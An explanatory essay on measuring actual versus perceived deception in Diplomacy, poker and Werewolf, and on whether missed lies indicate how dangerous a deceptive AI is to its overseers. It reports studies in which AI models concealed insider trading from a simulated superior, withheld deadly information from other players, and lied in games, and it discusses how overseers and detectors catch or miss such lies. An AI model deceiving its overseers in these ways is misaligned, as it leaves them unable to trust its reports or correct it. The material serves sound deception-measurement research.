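# Perceived and actual deception in negotiation, poker and social deduction games, and whether the gap measures dangerous AI

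## What sender labels and receiver labels record

In some studies of negotiation, poker and party games, researchers record both actual and perceived deception. The sender label records whether the sender of a message or the maker of a move was deceiving, and the receiver label records whether the person or model on the other end believed, at the time, that it was deceptive. The two labels often disagree. In one online game of Diplomacy, a board game about shifting alliances among European powers, the player commanding Italy answered an accusation from the player commanding Germany with "If I were lying to you, I'd smile and say 'that sounds great,'" and went on to profess honesty and partnership. Italy marked this message as a lie, but Germany marked it as true.

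*It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, collected 17,289 messages from twelve games of Diplomacy and asked senders and receivers to label them as truthful or deceptive during play. Researchers can use paired labels like these, which more recently also come from AI systems, to count the lies that receivers believed. If receivers perceive far less deception than there is, the deceiver looks dangerous, and if the deceiver is an AI, people may worry that it could deceive its overseers too. This raises the questions of whether a lie that its receiver missed counts as undetectable, and whether the gap between perceived and actual deception indicates how dangerous a deceptive AI is to the people who oversee it.

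### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) lists four conditions in the traditional one: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. A statement can also be a lie when nobody believes it, as when a child falsely claims to have no homework.

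On the traditional account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. Deceiving is narrower than lying because it must produce that belief, and wider because it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. In a case the encyclopedia borrows from Kant, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. In another of its cases, a man asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. Mary truthfully replies that the former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him last night. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in a passage that the University of Arkansas' *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces, also counts withholding information as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. The condition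 matters because some philosophers hold that merely keeping a person ignorant is not deception.

Strictly, a sender label records an attempt to deceive. "Deceive", like "persuade", implies success, so a sender who fails to create the false belief has only tried to deceive. Establishing that anyone was fooled also requires the receiver label. Research on games mostly ignores this distinction and calls a message deceptive if the sender meant it to mislead. That usage is convenient and does no harm as long as "deceptive" isn't taken to mean that the deception succeeded.

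A rival definition, from the philosopher Thomas Carson, is harder to apply to games. Carson holds that a person lies only when "warranting" a statement, which means promising or guaranteeing, openly or by implication, that it is true. On this view, two hardened negotiators who misstate their final price, each knowing that the other does the same, are not lying to each other. Diplomacy players are arguably in the same position, since they all know what sort of game they have joined. But Italy gave Germany "my word" in one message and marked that message as a lie, which looks like a clear case of warranting. Peskov and colleagues avoided the dispute by giving players a definition close to the traditional one, which described lying as saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. They also treated strategic omissions as deception.

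These labels depend on what somebody believes and intends, which is a problem when the sender is a language model. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and keeps quiet. An observer would call that deceit, even though the silence resulted from a coin toss and not from its expected effect on anybody. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead and to achieve some objective. Shkolnikov also discusses a less demanding definition from Park and colleagues, under which an AI deceives if it regularly leads others into false beliefs while pursuing some result other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals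 of its own.

The looser standard is usually the practical one for filling in a sender label, because a researcher can compare what a model said with the cards it held. But it is too loose for predicting what the model will do next. A system that conceals for advantage might keep quiet more often when more money is at stake, while the coin-tossing system will not.

### Four outcomes and four rates

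Pairing the labels gives four possible outcomes, and the correspondence between Italy and Germany contains all of them. The first is a truth believed. Early on, Italy warned Germany that England and France were each proposing an Italian attack on Munich; Italy marked the warning true and Germany believed it. The second is a truth doubted, which Peskov and colleagues named "Cassandra" after the prophetess whom nobody believed. Italy later wrote "You are my favorite" and marked it true, but Germany labelled it a lie, explaining that Austria was clearly the favourite. The third is a lie believed. The profession of honesty quoted at the start is an example, although Germany's next message rejected the talk of partnership, so Germany may not have fully believed it. The fourth is a lie caught, as when Italy gave its word that it had not asked about England's plans and both players marked the message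 as a lie.

Most comparisons depend on rates calculated from counts of the outcomes. The numbers in this table are invented, but lies are about as rare in it as in the Diplomacy games.

| | Receiver believed it | Receiver suspected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender was truthful** | 912 (truth believed) | 38 (truth doubted) | 950 |
| **Sender was deceiving** | 40 (lie believed) | 10 (lie caught) | 50 |
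| **Total** | 952 | 48 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are deceptive (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). The hit rate is the share of deceptive messages that the receiver suspected (10 of 50, or 20%). The miss rate is the share of deceptive messages that the receiver believed (40 of 50, or 80%), so it equals one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of truthful messages that the receiver suspected (38 of 950, or 4%).

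The rate gap, the share of messages suspected minus the share that were deceptive, can be near zero even when receivers suspect the wrong messages. In the bottom row, receivers suspected 48 messages and senders meant 50 to deceive, so the gap is −0.2 percentage points. Yet these receivers missed four out of five deceptive messages, and most of the messages they suspected were truthful.

The share of suspicions that are correct also depends on the base rate of lies. In the table, only 10 of the 48 suspicions are correct, about one in five. Suppose that half of the 1,000 messages had been lies and that the receivers had kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. They would have caught 100 lies and doubted 20 truths, so five suspicions in six would have been correct even though their judgement had not improved. A high hit rate by itself is also little evidence of skill, since a receiver who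 suspects everything catches every lie. Researchers need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to estimate discrimination (how well a receiver tells lies from truths) separately from the response threshold (how much evidence the receiver wants before calling something a lie).

### Three kinds of game

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a great power and fight over 34 supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins. Equal forces block each other, so a player generally needs another's help to advance. Before each move the players negotiate, usually in pairs, and then everyone reveals written orders at once. Calhamer (1975), who invented the game, writes in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that the negotiators "may say anything they wish, and nothing said is binding."

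In *Diplomacy*, anyone may lie to anyone at any time, but even a player set on betrayal has good reason to tell the truth for most of the game. One conversation on the University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* data page shows both. Russia proposed an alliance to Turkey and then agreed to keep the Black Sea free of forces. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed both. Russia marked its other five messages as truthful, including a final apology for stabbing Turkey in the back. Sender labels have to apply to individual messages here, because labeling Russia a liar would be wrong for five of its seven messages.

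Poker players hold private cards and bet over several rounds. A player facing a bet may match it (call), increase it (raise) or give up the hand (fold). If nobody folds to the last bet, the players show their cards and the best hand wins the money. A bluff is a bet on a weak hand, made in the hope that a player with a stronger hand will fold.

A poker player can bluff without saying anything, so a bluff is not a lie under the traditional definition, but it deceives whenever the opponent takes the weak hand for a strong one. A player with an excellent hand can also mislead by betting timidly to keep the others in, and a count of bluffs alone would leave that out. The cards provide a sender label that does not depend on players admitting to deception. However, they often stay face down, because when a bluff works and everyone folds, the bluffer usually does not have to show them.

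Werewolf and Mafia are essentially the same party game. Each player is secretly given a role. A small team of werewolves (or mafiosi), who know one another, plays against a larger group of villagers, who don't know anyone else's role. The werewolves choose a villager to kill each night, and the survivors then argue and vote to eliminate a suspect during the day. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win once they match the villagers in number.

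In social deduction games, a hidden role gives a player the motive to deceive. A werewolf has to pass as a villager throughout the game, whatever the conversation is about, whereas a Diplomacy player decides whether to deceive with each message. Researchers can read the roles from the game's records, but Peskov and colleagues point out that role-based labels are coarse because they treat a player as always lying or always truthful. A werewolf who correctly recalls how somebody voted yesterday has said something true, perhaps to help maintain the pretence of being a villager. Whether that remark counts as deceptive depends on whether researchers label the individual statement or the wider pretence, and that choice changes the base rate of deception they report for the game.

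### The overseer's problem

An overseer of an AI is a person or system responsible for checking the AI's conduct and able to correct or stop it. Examples are an engineer who reads a coding agent's report before accepting its work, and a second model that monitors the agent and can halt it. Shkolnikov discusses an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, played an investment manager in a simulation, traded on an insider tip and then avoided disclosing the tip when reporting to a fictional superior. Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters supplied the role and its objective, so the result does not show that the model developed a deceptive aim on its own. Even so, the superior was an overseer misinformed by the system under supervision, which is the situation people worry about.

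The miss rate looks like the number to worry about. An overseer who catches a lie can reverse the trade, restrict the system, retrain it, or review its earlier reports. A believed lie prompts none of these responses, and it also makes the overseer's records inaccurate. In the invented table, someone relying only on their own suspicions would have 48 doubtful messages, no way of knowing which ten were lies, and no sign of the other 40 lies.

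The gap between sender and receiver labels may still be the wrong measure of how dangerous an AI is. A Diplomacy player has to act before the next deadline, while an overseer can often check a report against logs or ask for a second opinion, and exposing one lie may be enough to get a system shut down. Some lies also do more harm than others. Believing forty false compliments could matter less than believing one false report that a safety test had passed, and neither label records the stakes. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) nonetheless presents Google DeepMind's Werewolf matches between AI models partly as safety research, since each model has to play both the villager who looks for deception and the werewolf who practises it, without the stakes of real deployment. It is unclear how far results from these matches apply to an overseer with different information and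 powers.

A lie is undetected if the receiver missed it, and undetectable if a stated detector, with stated information, cannot distinguish it from the truth. Germany caught just one of the dozens of lies that Italy marked in their correspondence, which makes Italy's lies look almost undetectable. But near the end, Germany disclosed that England had been forwarding Italy's most incriminating messages, and that Germany had known all along that Italy was passing Germany's plans to England. Anyone holding England's messages could therefore have exposed at least some of Italy's denials, whatever Germany's labels recorded. A different detector can also catch lies that the receiver missed. In the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing, the players missed 165 lies, and a statistical model that used the conversation and the balance of power flagged 28 of them. That result should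 be judged alongside the model's false alarms, because a program that flagged every message would have caught all 165. The other 137 lies got past both the player and the model, but a reader with access to the other players' conversations, or a much stronger model, might have caught some of them.

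## How each label is obtained and what can make it wrong

Errors in the two labels affect the rates differently. A wrong sender label counts a truthful message as deceptive, or the reverse, which changes the base rate and the sets of messages used to calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A wrong receiver label doesn't change the base rate, but it counts a believed message as suspected, or the reverse.

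### Asking the sender

The most direct way to find out whether people mean to deceive is to ask them when they send a message, as Peskov and colleagues did. Self-reports can identify lies that leave no other trace, such as a false claim of friendship, and true statements that the sender believes are false, like the prisoner's in *The Wall*.

People's beliefs can change while they write. In the first version of the experiment in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025), volunteers argued for a given statement and then reported whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if its writer did not. Someone who rejected the statement at first might have come to believe it by the end, and their text would then be wrongly labelled honest. In the next version, volunteers reported their belief both before and after writing. A Diplomacy player can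 likewise come to favour an alliance they proposed in bad faith, so a label given when the message is sent is better evidence than one given after the game.

Self-report also depends on what players think they should report. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 Diplomacy games between people and Cicero, an AI system from Meta. Senders could choose "truth", "lie" or "neutral", and players marked broken commitments, lies about other players, hedging about alliances and anything else that felt deceptive. Sender labels in the 2020 dataset are only true or false, so the same hedge could be labelled a lie in one study and true in the other. Players can also mislabel messages out of carelessness or embarrassment. If a player marks a lie as true and the receiver suspects it, the receiver's correct suspicion is recorded as a false alarm.

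### Checking the facts

When a message makes a checkable claim, researchers can label it without relying on the sender to be candid. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five settings for language models in which a program works out the label from the state of the game. In one, a card game called Bluff, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. The program labels the announcement deceptive if it doesn't match the cards. This label is about as good as a sender label gets, because the player has just looked at the cards.

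The label in their maze game is less clear-cut. A guide who sees the whole map directs an explorer who sees only the nearby part, and the guide earns money for every instruction. Any recommended move off a shortest path counts as deceptive, whether the guide misread the map or prolonged the journey for money. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so some of the "deception" may be incompetence.

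Checking statements against facts also misses some lies. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that public figures can lie about their opinions, which no fact-check will catch. Much of what Diplomacy players write to each other can't be fact-checked either. When Italy told Germany "You are my favorite", there was no fact, such as a poker player's cards, to check it against.

Silence is even harder to label. In a game designed for AI players by Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), one of four players learns which of four rooms is deadly. *Four Bridges* counts that player as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others, and acknowledges that this definition is broader than most. In most of the runs labeled deceptive for one model, Grok 4.6, the model kept quiet or endorsed a plan that put another player in the deadly room. Someone who thinks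 that merely leaving a person ignorant isn't deception would not count many of these runs.

A player can also look silent by accident. The game cuts off long messages without telling the sender, so a player may write a warning that nobody receives. Casey and colleagues therefore classified each run twice, once from what the informed player wrote and once from what the others received. The two classifications differed in 13 of 392 runs. Casey and colleagues judged the player's conduct by what it wrote, which seems right, since a lost warning isn't evidence of bad faith.

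### Using the player's role

Labels taken from a player's role in Mafia or Werewolf are coarse, as Peskov and colleagues warned, and they are coarser for long documents. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) describes a dataset from Mafiascum, an internet forum where people play Mafia. Each of its 9,676 documents contains everything one player wrote in one game, about 363 sentences on average, and gets a single label from the player's randomly assigned role. Every sentence in a mafioso's document therefore counts as deceptive, even if it is accurate.

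Role labels make the opposite mistake when villagers lie about their roles. Many versions of Werewolf have a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect someone from the werewolves. Both have good reason to hide their roles, but a label based on team treats their denials as truthful because they are on the village's side.

In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), AI players of Werewolf assessed the honesty of each of their own statements, so these labels can be compared with labels based on role. Werewolves made 74 of the 324 statements in the paper's breakdown by role, so counting only werewolves' statements as deceptive would give a base rate of 23%. The speakers marked 235 statements (73%) as deceptive, including 107 of the 150 made by ordinary villagers, who have no special role to protect and were instructed to be transparent.

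The villagers probably over-reported, because the form listed omission and misdirection as kinds of deception and many villagers admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. The figures also need some caution. Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns according to the paper's abstract, but they marked 56 of 74 statements as deceptive in the breakdown by role. Even so, the choice between labeling by role and by self-report can change the base rate by a factor of three for the same games.

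### Comparing promises with moves

In Diplomacy, players' promises can also be checked against the orders they later submit. Wongkamjan and colleagues define a broken commitment as an action that a player agreed to in a message but that does not appear in the player's final orders. This covers Germany agreeing to move to Sweden and then attacking England in Norway. It also covers Germany agreeing to move to Sweden, noticing a threat from France, and moving to Denmark without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count the second case as deception because the promise still affected what England believed and did, but Germany may have been sincere when it made the promise. The label also doesn't distinguish a player who enters the wrong order by mistake from one who breaks a promise deliberately and then claims to have made that mistake.

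The definition also misses a lie when a player promises a move with no intention of making it, then makes it anyway because the position has changed. It doesn't cover lies about anything other than moves, either. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies in the 2020 dataset into categories and found that deceptive moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages. Senders marked 5.1% of messages as lies, so at most about a third of those lies were about moves.

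Automated labeling also introduces errors. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to translate players' English into moves and compare those moves with the orders they gave. In a check on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It missed a case in which Italy agreed in bad faith to an alliance with Turkey, because the agreement named no move.

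A record of what the sender planned when making the promise would distinguish bad faith from a change of mind. Wongkamjan and colleagues had something close to this. People entered their intended moves before each round of negotiation, and Cicero's software logged the moves it based its messages on. But the researchers used these plans to measure persuasion, and judged broken commitments by the final orders alone.

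### When the sender is an AI

Few AI players come with a log of their intended moves. With an ordinary language model, researchers can look for evidence of intent by asking whether it was lying, giving it a private notepad, reading its written reasoning, or measuring activity inside the network, but none of these methods is conclusive. Shkolnikov's taxonomy names four errors that people make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from a deceptive output, and these errors help to show how strong each kind of evidence is.

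"Deferred commitment" means treating a model's later report of a choice, or of a reason, as proof that the choice or reason existed earlier. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked what the model had chosen, its answers across runs were spread over all ten options. When the transcript already contained the secret choice, the models assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%.

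In *WOLF*, speakers assess each of their own statements after making it. A model's report that it was a werewolf is probably reliable, since its instructions contain the role. Its report of why it accused someone is weaker evidence, because the accusation is already in the transcript and the model can make up a reason to fit it. In Shkolnikov's experiment, explanations likewise matched whichever choice the model had happened to make.

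Notes written before the message avoid this problem but have others. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a werewolf that writes privately, "Emma is defending me; likely a Villager", and then says in public, "Raj's hesitation is suspicious". The remark looks deceptive because werewolves know who the other werewolves are, so this one knows whether Raj is innocent, but the private note contains no plan to mislead anyone. Casey and colleagues also collect private thoughts but don't use them in the labels. A model can deceive without writing the deception down, and it may write its notes differently because they are on record.

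Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can show when a deceptive answer becomes likely. Merrill and Srivastava cut a model's reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings. They call a sentence a deceptive commitment point if including it raises the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points. By majority vote, people who had read the reasoning up to just before such a sentence predicted deception in 26% of cases, and in 79% after they had also read the sentence.

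So the reasoning often contains a recognisable decision, but a sharp jump appeared in only 16% to 58% of the deceptive cases, depending on the model. Errors in the underlying label also carry over to this method. In the maze game, a jump might mark when the guide misread the map rather than when it decided to cheat.

Measurements inside the network can show whether the model favoured the false answer. A language model scores the possible next words, and a sampling rule then picks one, which isn't always the one with the highest score. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for blaming the model's preferences for an unlucky pick. In one test, models had to say whether an equipment log with seven warnings contained more than five. Where the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models could prefer the true one. But the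 rule made false answers impossible in most cases. Gemma could give one in 123 of 480 cases, and Qwen in only 31. Random selection does produce bad labels, but how often depends on the settings.

A model may prefer the false answer because of an ordinary mistake. "Utility misattribution" means treating that preference as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it. Shkolnikov tested for this with a simulated trader that had acted on inside information and had to report to a manager called Amy. Gemma's preference for concealing the source of the information was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Amy's knowledge should not affect the answers of a model that was merely confused about the facts. This is the best evidence of intent in the study, but it depended heavily on the wording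 of the question. With negatively phrased questions, the difference fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

Researchers could run the same kind of test in a game by replaying the moment of a suspected lie with a receiver who already knows the truth. If the model still makes the same false statement, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

Interventions on the network also give causal evidence. Merrill and Srivastava found that altering certain small groups of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) made deceptive outcomes less likely, even in games they had not used to choose the heads. This shows that these heads help to produce the outputs labelled deceptive. But as Shkolnikov argues, making a model more truthful with such interventions doesn't show that it had favoured falsehoods because they mislead.

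The last error, "emergence misattribution", is to assume that the model came up with the deceptive strategy by itself. Telling the simulated trader to protect its gains, and that an honest report would forfeit them, had much less effect than also telling it how to mislead Amy, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Who thought of the plan hardly matters for labelling messages in a game of Werewolf, since a model prompted to play a werewolf misleads the villagers either way, but it matters much more for predicting what the model would do without the prompt.

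### What the receiver believed

The receiver label is easier to obtain in one respect, because it requires only a belief and not an intention. The simplest method is to make the receiver choose between "true" and "lie", but this hides any doubt. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Are You Hiding Something From Me?*, showed students videos of people describing their first impressions of a foreign country, half of them lying. Students who had to choose called 46% of the statements lies, while those who could also answer "unsure" called 33% lies. Both groups were equally accurate, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If researchers count "unsure" as not suspecting, offering that option therefore lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Researchers comparing two studies with different answer options can mistake this effect for a difference in gullibility.

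A graded suspicion score keeps more information than a yes-or-no verdict. In *WOLF*, each listener gives a verdict on whether a statement is deceptive and a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The scores let a researcher see how the hit rate and false-alarm rate change with the cut-off for "suspected". The benchmark also keeps a running score for each pair of players, which is 0.7 times the latest suspicion plus 0.3 times the previous running score. If a listener's running score for a player is 0.8 and they give the player's next statement 0.2, the running score becomes 0.38. The running score is a reasonable summary of trust in a player, but it would be a poor label for the statement, because almost two thirds of the 0.38 comes from earlier remarks.

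All the other players assess each statement, so when a werewolf speaks, the judges include the other werewolf, who already knows the speaker's role. If that partner flags the lie, the average hit rate rises even though nobody has detected anything.

Neither method shows whether the message changed the receiver's mind, which requires knowing what the receiver believed before and after it. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that measuring deception properly would require this and leave it for future work, but their test of persuasion makes a similar comparison between a player's earlier plan and final move. They count Germany as persuaded if it planned to move to the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany then moved to Sweden. Without a record of the earlier plan, a player who was going to Sweden anyway would also be counted as persuaded. Doing the same for beliefs would mean questioning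 receivers twice per message, which would be demanding in a game with ten-minute turns.

Researchers can also infer belief from what the receiver does. *Machine Learning-based Lie Detector applied to a Novel Annotated Game Dataset* (2021) uses a card game in which the next player either accepts a claim about some face-down cards and plays on, or challenges it, and the cards are then checked. A challenge is fairly good evidence of suspicion. Acceptance is weaker evidence of belief, because a player who has doubts may still think a challenge too risky. Calls in poker and votes in Werewolf have the same weakness, since the size of the pot or pressure from the group can decide them. If researchers treat every failure to act as belief, they will underestimate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

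*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, an earlier study of Diplomacy, infers what players believed from what they did. In one exchange, Austria warmly thanks Germany for a proposed joint attack, then immediately betrays Germany. The study concludes that Germany did not expect the betrayal, since otherwise it would have attacked first. That is plausible, but a player who suspects an ally may have no good way to attack first, or may prefer to wait. In the games that Peskov and colleagues recorded, the German player knew that Italy was passing on German plans and kept writing to Italy anyway.

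A third party who reads the transcript later cannot supply the receiver label. This reader may know how the game ended or have seen other players' letters, but lacks the receiver's history with the sender and has nothing to lose. Street and Richardson's students were third parties too, because the speakers in the videos were addressing a supposed film director. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), people outside the laboratory detect lies mainly through evidence, prior knowledge and an understanding of motives. A later reader may have much more of these than the receiver or much less, so the reader's hit rate could overestimate or underestimate the receiver's.

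Language models that label transcripts can be biased. Velutharambath and colleagues found that models treated factual correctness and expressions of opinion as signs of honesty, which would make them miss a true statement meant to mislead. Casey and colleagues use models more safely. A panel of three describes what each message says without knowing the players' roles or the outcome, and fixed rules then combine those descriptions with the facts of the game. This produces a sender label, which doesn't measure whether the other players believed the message.

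### How asking, incentives and memory change the labels

Asking people whether they suspect a lie can make them suspect one. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people passively believe what they hear until something, such as a question about honesty, brings deception to mind. Psychologists often have assistants pose as fellow participants, and Levine reports that real participants almost never suspect them. When experimenters ask for a judgement, people catch somewhat under half of the lies. Suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

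They cancel out only if lies and truths are about equally common. In the invented table of 950 truths and 50 lies, if asking raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points, receivers catch 15 lies instead of 10 but doubt 133 truths instead of 38. The rate gap goes from −0.2 to +9.8 points, and receivers who would have been fairly trusting if not asked now look paranoid.

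This may not happen in Diplomacy. In the University of Maryland's sample conversation, Turkey labelled six messages from Russia and marked them all true, including two lies. Players who answer the same question hundreds of times may stop thinking about it. Asking about a random selection of messages in some games and every message in others would show how much asking affects the labels.

An AI receiver's judgment can depend on how it is asked. Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models called most texts truthful when asked simply, but leaned towards "deceptive" when told to reason step by step first. The listeners in *WOLF* reason before answering, and on average they flagged between 50% and 62% of statements as deceptive, depending on the speaker's role. In Levine's research on people, by contrast, judges always accept more than half of messages as honest. The way the models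 were asked may explain part of the difference, and so may the setting, because Werewolf players know that somebody is lying.

Expecting lies should also raise both rates, though perhaps not equally. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, most people who read statements about sexual harassment without further context believed them. Learning of a motive to lie made readers more doubtful, except when the statement was of high quality. If game players react the same way, expecting lies will make them more suspicious of clumsy truth-tellers than of polished liars, so false alarms could rise faster than hits. The labels would still be correct, since the players really are suspicious, but their rates would be a poor guide to people who don't expect deception.

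If a study pays senders for every lie that a receiver believes, senders have a reason to tell small lies that nobody would question and to label borderline remarks as lies. Both raise the base rate of lies and lower the hit rate, even though receivers are no worse at detecting lies. Paying receivers for the lies they catch will raise both hits and false alarms unless the study also penalizes wrong accusations.

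In the University of Maryland's data, a receiver label can be true, false or missing. The sample conversation has one missing label, on Russia's final apology, which was sent when Turkey had no supply centres left and little reason to keep labelling messages. Suppose that receivers catch 10 of 50 lies, believe 30 and leave 10 unlabelled. The hit rate is 25% if the researchers drop the unlabelled lies and 20% if they count them as believed, but it could be as high as 40% if the receivers suspected all ten. Missing labels on truths make the false-alarm rate uncertain in the same way.

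When some players are AIs, whole categories of messages can lack one of the labels. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected 27,665 messages, but the AI player, Cicero, didn't label the messages it sent as honest or deceptive, or the messages it received as believed or not. Only the 2,276 messages that people sent to other people, about 8% of the total, have both labels.

Researchers could avoid interrupting the game by questioning players afterwards. Meta's original study of Cicero did this, asking players after the games whether any opponent had been a computer. Psychologists use similar questions, called suspicion probes, which the Association for Psychological Science describes as asking participants after an experiment what they thought it was about. But hindsight can distort the answers. A player who has just been betrayed may remember having suspected it, and one whose ally stayed loyal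 may forget having had doubts. These errors would raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate, making receivers look more discerning than they were.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. Several studies have found that participants who claim to have been suspicious behaved as though the deception had worked, which could mean that they recognised the deception only later. The preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* examined this explanation and found no support for it. However, it studied suspicion of an experiment, and a Diplomacy player who has lost an ally and three supply centres may have a stronger motive to remember things differently.

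## Negotiation: Diplomacy players, human and AI

Peskov and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight by collecting both labels during play. Players moved their pieces on Backstabbr, a website that runs Diplomacy games, and wrote to each other through a bot on the chat service Discord. The bot held every message until the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie, so senders couldn't skip the question. After delivery, the bot asked the recipient whether the message seemed to be a lie, but recipients sometimes didn't answer.

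Peskov and colleagues asked players to label each message as a whole, and to mark any message that mixed truths with lies as a lie. Messages averaged about 21 words, but some ran to several paragraphs, and one of Italy's opening letters to Germany was long enough to crash the bot. A receiver who suspected a long message may have doubted a different sentence from the one the sender made up, but the labels would still count the lie as detected.

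Most of the players knew the game well. The average participant had played more than fifty games of Diplomacy, and claimed to be better than average at lying and at least average at spotting lies. Some were beginners, including the Germany player who believed so many of Italy's lies. That player told Italy it was their first game, and marked the message as true.

Players received at least $40 for finishing a game, which could take a month. The winner got another $24, which the surviving players split if they agreed to a draw, and the player with the most believed lies got $10. Peskov and colleagues kept that last bonus low so that players wouldn't lie just to win it. They also monitored the games and found that no one marked more than about a fifth of their messages as lies. Some players may still have added a few safe lies to win the bonus.

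### One lie in five

Peskov and colleagues trained their computer models on nine games containing 13,132 messages. Senders marked 591 of these messages as lies (4.5%), and receivers suspected 566 (4.3%). The rate gap is −0.2 percentage points, as in the invented table, and it is just as misleading because most of the messages receivers suspected were not lies.

In the two games set aside for testing, receivers caught 42 of 207 lies, or 20%. If they did equally well in the nine training games, they caught about 120 of the 591 lies there, and nearly 450 of the 566 messages they suspected were truthful.

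Peskov and colleagues' other results contradict their statement that humans "spot 93.9% of lies". Players scored 22.5 for detecting lies on F1, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of suspicions that were correct. With a hit rate of 20%, that score means that about a quarter of suspicions were correct, so receivers must have suspected about 166 messages, of which 124 were truthful. With a hit rate of 93.9%, the same score would require about 1,500 suspicions among the 2,475 test messages, more than 1,300 of them false alarms. But the players and the best computer model both judged 2,055 of those messages correctly, so the players misjudged at most 420.

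The 93.9% may describe truthful messages. The average of the players' F1 scores for lies and for truths was 58.1, so their score for truths must have been 93.7. Even if this explanation is wrong, 20% is the figure to use for lies.

This hit rate has its own weaknesses. It comes from two seven-player games, so one skilled liar or trusting ally could change it a lot. Lies also made up 8.4% of messages in these games, a higher share than in the nine training games.

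The players caught lies that they could check with a third player, such as one sender's denial of something Turkey had reported. They tended to miss lies that took the form of promises of long-term alliance, lengthy apologies, or stories that blamed another country for spreading disinformation. A receiver has little way to check a promise of lasting friendship until the sender attacks.

### Italy's five-way draw

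The game that contains Italy's letters to Germany shows how a few plans can produce most of the missed lies. Italy first plotted with Austria to divide Turkey, while assuring Turkey that it would not attack. Turkey believed the first assurance, which came with an apology for a slow reply after a rough day at work. Turkey saw through the later ones, but by then Italy had the advantage. Meanwhile, Italy offered England a long-term alliance against France, mixing one large lie with several small truths. The alliance eliminated France.

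Italy then persuaded England to betray its long-time ally Germany by arguing that England would soon have nowhere left to expand. England accepted Italy's help and expected something in return. In the game's year 1906, Italy lied to England and attacked it.

By 1907 Italy was too strong for any one opponent, and the four other survivors (Austria, England, Germany and Russia) joined forces. Italy wrote to congratulate them all on outplaying it, said it was outnumbered and losing enthusiasm for the game, and proposed "that we draw and hug it out." It also lied to each player separately about wanting the draw. They had all seen Italy betray its allies, but they marked its messages as truthful and expected the game to end that year. Instead, Italy attacked and knocked out Austria.

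Italy won the $10 for the most successful lies but didn't win the game outright. The game lasted ten game-years, and Italy shared the winner's money with the other survivors. The lie about the draw fooled everyone it was meant to fool but failed in its purpose, so the number of believed lies doesn't measure how much the liar gained.

Across the whole game, senders marked 8% of messages as lies and receivers suspected 3%, a rate gap of about −5 percentage points. Across the nine training games, the gap was close to zero. Much of the difference probably comes from 1907, the year with the most lies, when Italy repeated one false intention to four people over many messages. The hit rate counts each message separately, but a player who believed in the draw was likely to believe every message about it. Treating these messages as independent tests of the players' judgement would make the result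 look more certain than it is.

Players did sometimes learn from a liar's record. In another of the twelve games, an ambitious Russia broke two promises in a row. The other players dismissed its excuses and apologies as lies, and Russia was soon defeated. Italy had a worse record, but the others still believed it, perhaps because a draw suited them and Italy's claim to be outnumbered was plausible.

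### People against Cicero

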